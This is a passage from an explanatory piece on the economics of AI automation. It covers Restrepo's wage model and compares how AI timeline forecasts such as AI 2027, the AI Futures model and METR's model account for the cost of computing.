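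In this model, when computing becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, the worker's wage falls to match the cost of the computing, and the worker can keep working at that lower wage. A forecast of when AI becomes cheaper than today's wage is therefore not necessarily a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live performance is probably supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but people may still do some supplementary work without AI because their wages are too low to justify the computing power needed to automate it. The limit on wages therefore applies to this work too. As computing power grows, output grows too, but wages stay tied to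 *A* × *α* and labour's share of income approaches zero.

#### Gradual and sudden automation

How wages get to that level depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least computing. Workers gradually move to harder tasks, and their wages change continuously, falling at times. If computing is plentiful but good enough algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers with the last scarce skills earn a premium until AI can do their last remaining task, when their pay drops suddenly.

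The cost ratio *R* indicates which case applies to a task. If AI costs more than a person when it first becomes able to do the task, the cost of computing delays automation, and the waiting-time formula gives the length of the delay. If AI is cheaper from the start, there is no wait. Agents that complete software tasks for a few per cent of the human cost fit this second case, in which pay falls suddenly. The cost of review and set-up, which Restrepo's model leaves out, would spread those falls over a longer period.

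A toy model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, also lets wages respond. It divides mental work into five levels of difficulty, each with its own wage premium and number of capable people. It caps the wage for a task at the task's value. Without the cap, a shortage of people for the hardest remaining work could push their wages up indefinitely.

#### Whether workers gain

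Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would do this if it paid better than working alongside AI, so total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. Individual groups of workers could still lose a lot.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. A zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the argument then applies only to wages plus the income from such resources, and many workers do not own any. The baseline is also an economy with no computing at all. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could lose from the remaining steps even if they gained from the whole process. They cite evidence that wages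 fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

### How timeline models treat cost

Forecasts of powerful AI are mostly about when a system will be able to do some kind of work, usually AI research. Some include the system's cost in the definition of the milestone, some treat it as a limit on the budget, and others leave it out.

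AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published in 2025, defines a "superhuman coder" partly by cost. The system must let an AI company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as a person. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 engineers and a computing budget of $10 billion a year, the agents would do the work of 900,000 engineers for $500 million, which is about $560 per engineer per year, or 28 cents an hour. Such a system would have become cheaper than human engineers long before it met the definition.

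The later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a much easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This system only has to match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, again using 5% of the company's computing. If all 1,000 engineers in the example are coders, the company could spend $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, to replace each of them. That is 900 times as much per hour of work as before, and more than many engineers earn. A company could therefore reach this milestone before AI became cheaper than its staff.

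The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecast now relies mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simple version, one author estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

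Uplift measures speed without counting cost, so an engineer who works twice as fast has an uplift of 2 even if the company spends three extra salaries on tokens. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also makes a forecast from AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers are willing to pay. But revenue depends on prices as well as on the amount of work. If revenue grew sixfold in a year while the price of each piece of work fell fivefold, customers would be buying 30 times as much work. The update acknowledges that its revenue method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing that companies use for inference.

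METR's model, by Thomas Kwa, leaves out the cost of running AI. Kwa assumes that AI does automated tasks so much faster than people that those tasks never hold up research. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). It doubles at 50% automation and increases a hundredfold at 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032.

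Kwa also assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate, starting at fivefold a year, which may be too optimistic for inference. For models sized to minimise training cost, a fivefold gain in training efficiency makes each token only about 2.2 times cheaper. At that rate, the wait for o3's capability would be 16 months instead of 8.

Leaving out cost probably does little harm to forecasts about AI companies, which have large computing budgets and a strong reason to spend them on faster research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. For the rest of the economy, forecasters have to add the time it takes for the cost to fall. If the insurer in the earlier example pays its claims staff $40 an hour and needs no review, it can start using a $1,000-an-hour system two years after the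 AI company does with a fivefold yearly fall in cost, or six years after with a 1.7-fold fall.
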